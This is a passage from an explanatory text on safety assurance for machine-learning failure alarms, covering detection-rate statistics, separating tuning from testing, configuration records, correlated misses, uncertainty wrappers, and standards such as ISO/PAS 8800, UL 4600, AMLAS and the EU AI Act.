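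Failures are slow to collect. If 1% of crossings fail, the shuttle needs about 30,000 crossings to produce 300 failures. If one 30-second recording shows a failure in 300 camera frames, those frames count as one failure. Failures at the same junction may also share a cause. If 300 failures come from 30 junctions, and the alarm catches either all or none of the failures at each junction, the test is only as strong as one with 30 independent failures. With no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is then 9.5%.

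The bound also applies only to failures like those in the test. Paterson and colleagues recommend verification data that over-represents difficult but realistic cases, such as fog combined with low light. Such data helps find weaknesses, but the detection rate on it may differ from the rate in normal use. To claim a rate for normal use, a developer needs a random sample of failures from normal use or has to weight the difficult cases by how often they occur.

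A detection rate does not show how safe the shuttle is. If 1% of crossings fail and the alarm misses up to 35% of the failures, up to 0.35% of crossings fail without a warning. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, for assuming that someone has already made this decision and set target error rates for the AI component. According to the framework, no such targets exist for level 3 systems, which drive themselves under certain conditions but may ask a person to take over.

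### Tuning and testing on the same failures

Many of the alarms described earlier have a noise scale that someone chose because it detected failures well. The failures used to choose that scale can't also serve as evidence for the safety case's claim.

Suppose an alarm's true miss rate is 5% at every noise setting. It would flag all of 60 test failures only 4.6% of the time, so a developer who tests one setting and sees no misses can reasonably claim a miss rate below 5%. If she instead tries 20 settings on the same 60 failures and reports the best one, the chance that at least one setting flags them all is 61%, assuming that misses are independent across settings. With six settings, as many as Liu and colleagues tried, the chance is 25%. Neighbouring settings tend to miss the same failures, so the real effect is usually smaller, but nobody can correct for it reliably afterwards.

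The remedy is to choose the setting and threshold on one set of failures, freeze them, and count misses on another set. Lee and Har followed this principle by tuning on green cups and testing on black ones. The method of Paterson and colleagues requires verification to be independent of development for the same reason. If the developer sees the misses, adjusts the threshold and repeats the test on the same failures, the second result is not independent evidence. She needs new failures, and collecting 300 of them takes another 30,000 crossings.

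### What to record, and when to test again

The measured rates belong to one configuration. A safety case therefore has to record every setting that affects the spread.

| What to record | What a change can do |
|---|---|
| Model version and numerical precision | Change both the errors and the spread |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | Change the order of the cases |
| Dropout rate or perturbation strength, and the layers it affects | Rescale the scores or change their order |
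| Number of samples | Give the outputs more or fewer chances to differ |
| Random seeds, or how the software draws them | Trigger an alarm in one run but not the next |
| Prompt, and the model that groups the answers | Change which answers count as different |
| Threshold and averaging period | Shift both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate |
| Camera or scanner, and image processing | Change the typical size of the scores |

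Drawing more samples to improve precision can also make an alarm sound more often on easy cases. Suppose the alarm sounds if any sampled answer differs from the rest, and on easy cases the model gives a different answer 2% of the time. With ten samples, about 18% of easy cases trigger the alarm, and with 20 samples about 33% do.

If the deployed software draws new random numbers for each case, the test should do the same, with one draw per failure. Repeating a test with new seeds until the results look good is another form of tuning.

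Both rates need a new test after retraining, a change of noise scale or sensor, or a move to a different town or hospital. Changes to the computing platform can matter too. Paterson and colleagues describe a road-sign detector that runs on a smaller software library in the vehicle than in development. The smaller library stores the weights at lower precision, so they repeat the verification on the vehicle's hardware. If a new chip reproduces the old scores on a large set of stored inputs, that comparison may be enough.

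A new hazard can also require a new test, even if the software stays the same. Developers of a system for diagnosing prostate cancer used the same assurance method and found a hazard during deployment that they had missed at the design stage. The software could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map. A disagreement score for the diagnosis would not necessarily be higher in such cases, because the diagnosis was right.

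The provider of a commercial language model may replace the weights without changing the model's name. The new model may make fewer errors but repeat the remaining ones more consistently, so that the disagreement score misses errors it used to catch. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), on language models in vehicles, distinguishes upstream assurance, which concerns the model provider, from downstream assurance, which concerns the system built on the model. It argues that this distinction fundamentally changes how safety engineers have to deal with providers.

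The simplest protection is a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes. A hospital can also rerun 200 stored cases every day. If the alarm normally flags about 40 of them, chance alone gives a standard deviation of at most 5.7, so a drop to 20 almost certainly means something has changed. The hospital should then stop relying on the alarm until it has repeated the test. An unchanged count is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the model may have started to make different errors with the same amount of disagreement, which the hospital can detect only by using cases with known answers.

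### When the alarm fails together with the model

An alarm that samples paths from the planner uses the same camera images and weights as the planner. If glare hides a cyclist, none of the sampled paths will account for the cyclist, so they may agree and not trigger the alarm.

It is wrong to multiply the planner's failure rate by the alarm's error rate on ordinary crossings. Suppose the planner fails in 1% of crossings and the alarm is wrong in 5% of all crossings. Multiplying gives one unflagged failure in 2,000 crossings. But the shuttle's alarm missed 30% of the failures in its test, so the estimate should be six in 2,000.

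Another check helps most if it fails for different reasons than the disagreement score does. For the shuttle, this could be a laser scanner with simple software that stops the vehicle when an object is in its path. For a hospital, it could be a laboratory test or a rule that blocks any dose above the permitted maximum. A second language model is a weaker check because models from different companies share many of their errors.

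Suppose the disagreement alarm misses 30% of failures and the scanner misses 20%. If the misses are independent, 6% of failures escape both. If the alarm also misses every failure the scanner misses, 20% escape both, and adding the alarm to the scanner doesn't reduce the share of missed failures. Fog could cause such overlap by affecting both the camera and the scanner. Developers therefore have to run both checks on the same failures and count the joint misses. The second check will usually also add false alarms.

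Testing alone isn't a practical way to show that a risk is very low. Claiming a miss rate below 0.01% would require about 30,000 independent failures without a miss. Safety engineers usually add several layers of protection so that they can rely less on the AI component. Bloomfield and colleagues' templates include such a design, with a safety monitor around a system that contains machine learning.

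### Uncertainty wrappers

A safety case can also include a bound on the error probability for each type of situation. Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced the uncertainty wrapper, which estimates this probability from outside the model. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) contrasts such "outside-model" estimates with "inside-model" ones. Dropout and sampled answers produce inside-model estimates.

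The wrapper accounts for three sources of uncertainty: model fit (errors that remain even under good conditions), data quality (problems such as rain on the camera), and scope compliance (whether the system is operating where its developers intended). A decision tree sorts held-out cases into groups with similar conditions, and the wrapper calculates an upper bound on the error rate in each group.

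For example, if the model made no errors on a group of 1,000 images of light rain, the bound on its error rate is 0.3% at 95% confidence. If the vehicle has a 99% chance of being within its intended area, and the wrapper counts everything outside that area as an error, the combined bound is 1 − 0.997 × 0.99 ≈ 1.3%.

Kläs and Jöckel's *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components* shows how the wrapper's bound on the error probability can differ from the network's own confidence. In its example, a network detects a 50 km/h speed limit with 99.99% confidence, but the wrapper's bound is 0.2%, 1.7% or 100%, depending on the situation. A bound of 100% gives no assurance.

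A developer could use a disagreement score as one of the conditions that define the groups. The wrapper would then attach an observed error rate to a group such as "high disagreement in rain", and the score's arbitrary scale would not matter as long as the configuration stayed fixed. As with any test on held-out cases, the bounds hold only if new cases in a group resemble the old ones, and they are wide when the tree has many small groups. A slight increase in rain can also move a case into another group and change its estimate abruptly, the problem that Gerber and colleagues address.

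Conformal prediction, by contrast, chooses the error rate first and adjusts the set of answers to meet it. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (2023) compares the statistical guarantees of the two methods. Gross, Kläs and colleagues (2023) extended the wrapper to account for earlier predictions in video and other sequences, which matters because successive frames are not independent.

### Standards and regulation

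The most specific document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers both AI that performs a vehicle function and AI that acts as a safety mechanism, so a disagreement alarm can be covered even if it only monitors another system. ISO says AI technology is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements, so the document sets out principles for building a separate assurance argument for each project.

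One of its clauses covers requirements "to manage uncertainty", and others cover the design of thresholds and validation after retraining. The August 2024 draft from ISO includes uncertainty quantification in an annex of possible technical measures. That annex is informative, which in an ISO document means it contains advice and no requirements.

ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) examines how to combine evidence to show that a system meets the quantitative acceptance criteria that ISO 21448 requires. It cites other researchers' recommendation to state guarantees that hold whenever the inputs satisfy listed assumptions. The shuttle's claim also has this form. The certification company UL notes that engineers cannot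 do the analysis with metrics that don't relate to the acceptance criteria. AUROC on its own has this problem because it doesn't give the miss rate or false-alarm rate at the threshold in use.

UL 4600, a standard for products that operate without human supervision, requires a safety case and contains long lists of topics to consider. Developers have to consider every required topic and argue that the risk is acceptable, according to the scope reproduced by GlobalSpec. The ANSI listing describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

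Paterson and colleagues developed their method, AMLAS, at the University of York for several industries. Its six stages run from defining the component's role to monitoring it after deployment. Researchers have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends sepsis treatment and to one that reports wildfires, where the two main hazards were missing a real fire and reporting a false one. England's National Health Service has published supplementary guidance for using it in healthcare. AMLAS mainly concerns conventional machine learning, not large language models.

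In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), its British counterpart, the MHRA, and Health Canada published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021. The principles include keeping training and test data independent, assessing the clinician and the software as a team, and monitoring deployed models. FDA guidance also lets manufacturers get specified changes authorised in advance if they provide a plan for validating them. A provider's unannounced update would be hard to fit into such a plan.

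US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A disagreement score doesn't supply that basis. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limitations, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and the system's instructions must state the accuracy metrics. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under other EU safety laws. The Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to separate type-approval rules.

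| Document or method | Does it ask for uncertainty estimates? | Does it separate aleatoric from epistemic? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | It has a clause on managing uncertainty, and its draft lists quantification as a possible measure | Not in its clause headings |
| ISO 21448 | It requires acceptance criteria, not a particular uncertainty score | No, it distinguishes known from unknown hazardous scenarios |
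| UL 4600 | Its scope leaves the method to the developer | Not in its scope |
| AMLAS | Optional, as one signal for monitoring | No |
| Uncertainty wrappers | Yes, for each output | No, they use model fit, data quality and scope |
| FDA, MHRA and Health Canada principles | They mention uncertainty in inputs and outputs as a design consideration | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | No | No |

### Whether the case needs the two kinds of uncertainty

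*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) adds a third kind of uncertainty, ontological uncertainty, for things entirely missing from the developers' picture of the world. It argues for separating the kinds because they call for different countermeasures. If the shuttle fails because other drivers behave unpredictably, it should probably approach junctions more slowly, but if its training data contain too few trams, the developer should collect more examples with them. She cannot tell from the miss rate alone which of these to do.

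The opposing view is that assurance should rest on measured failure detection. *Safe AI* (2022) describes assurance as building a convincing case that failures are rare. The shuttle's developer can count flagged failures without deciding why the paths differed. A wrong label may even do harm, because if she records the tram failures as "aleatoric", a colleague may conclude that more data would not help.

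Part of the dispute arises because *Safe AI* and *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) also use the same words for uncertainty about the safety argument itself. The shuttle's alarm missed 30% of the tested failures, but its true miss rate could be 35%. This uncertainty is epistemic in the ordinary sense, because testing the alarm on more failures would reduce it. The developer can calculate it from the counts of missed and tested failures, without any uncertainty estimate from the model.

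Measured detection is the stronger basis for the claim about the alarm, but it covers only the kinds of failure in the test. If a score tracked missing knowledge, a developer could argue that it would also rise for an untested hazard, such as the first overturned trailer on the route. To support that argument, the score would need to have passed the validity tests far from the training data. Vakalis's world models failed there because their disagreement stopped tracking error when the actions became random. Until a developer has such evidence for her own system, she should limit the claim to the tested conditions and use a separate check to detect when the shuttle leaves them.

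The distinction still helps the developer choose what to try next. They can treat "too few trams" as a hypothesis and check it by adding relevant data, as in the validity tests. If failures near trams fall from 40 to 5 per 1,000 new crossings, and the control model shows no such drop, the missing data probably caused the failures.
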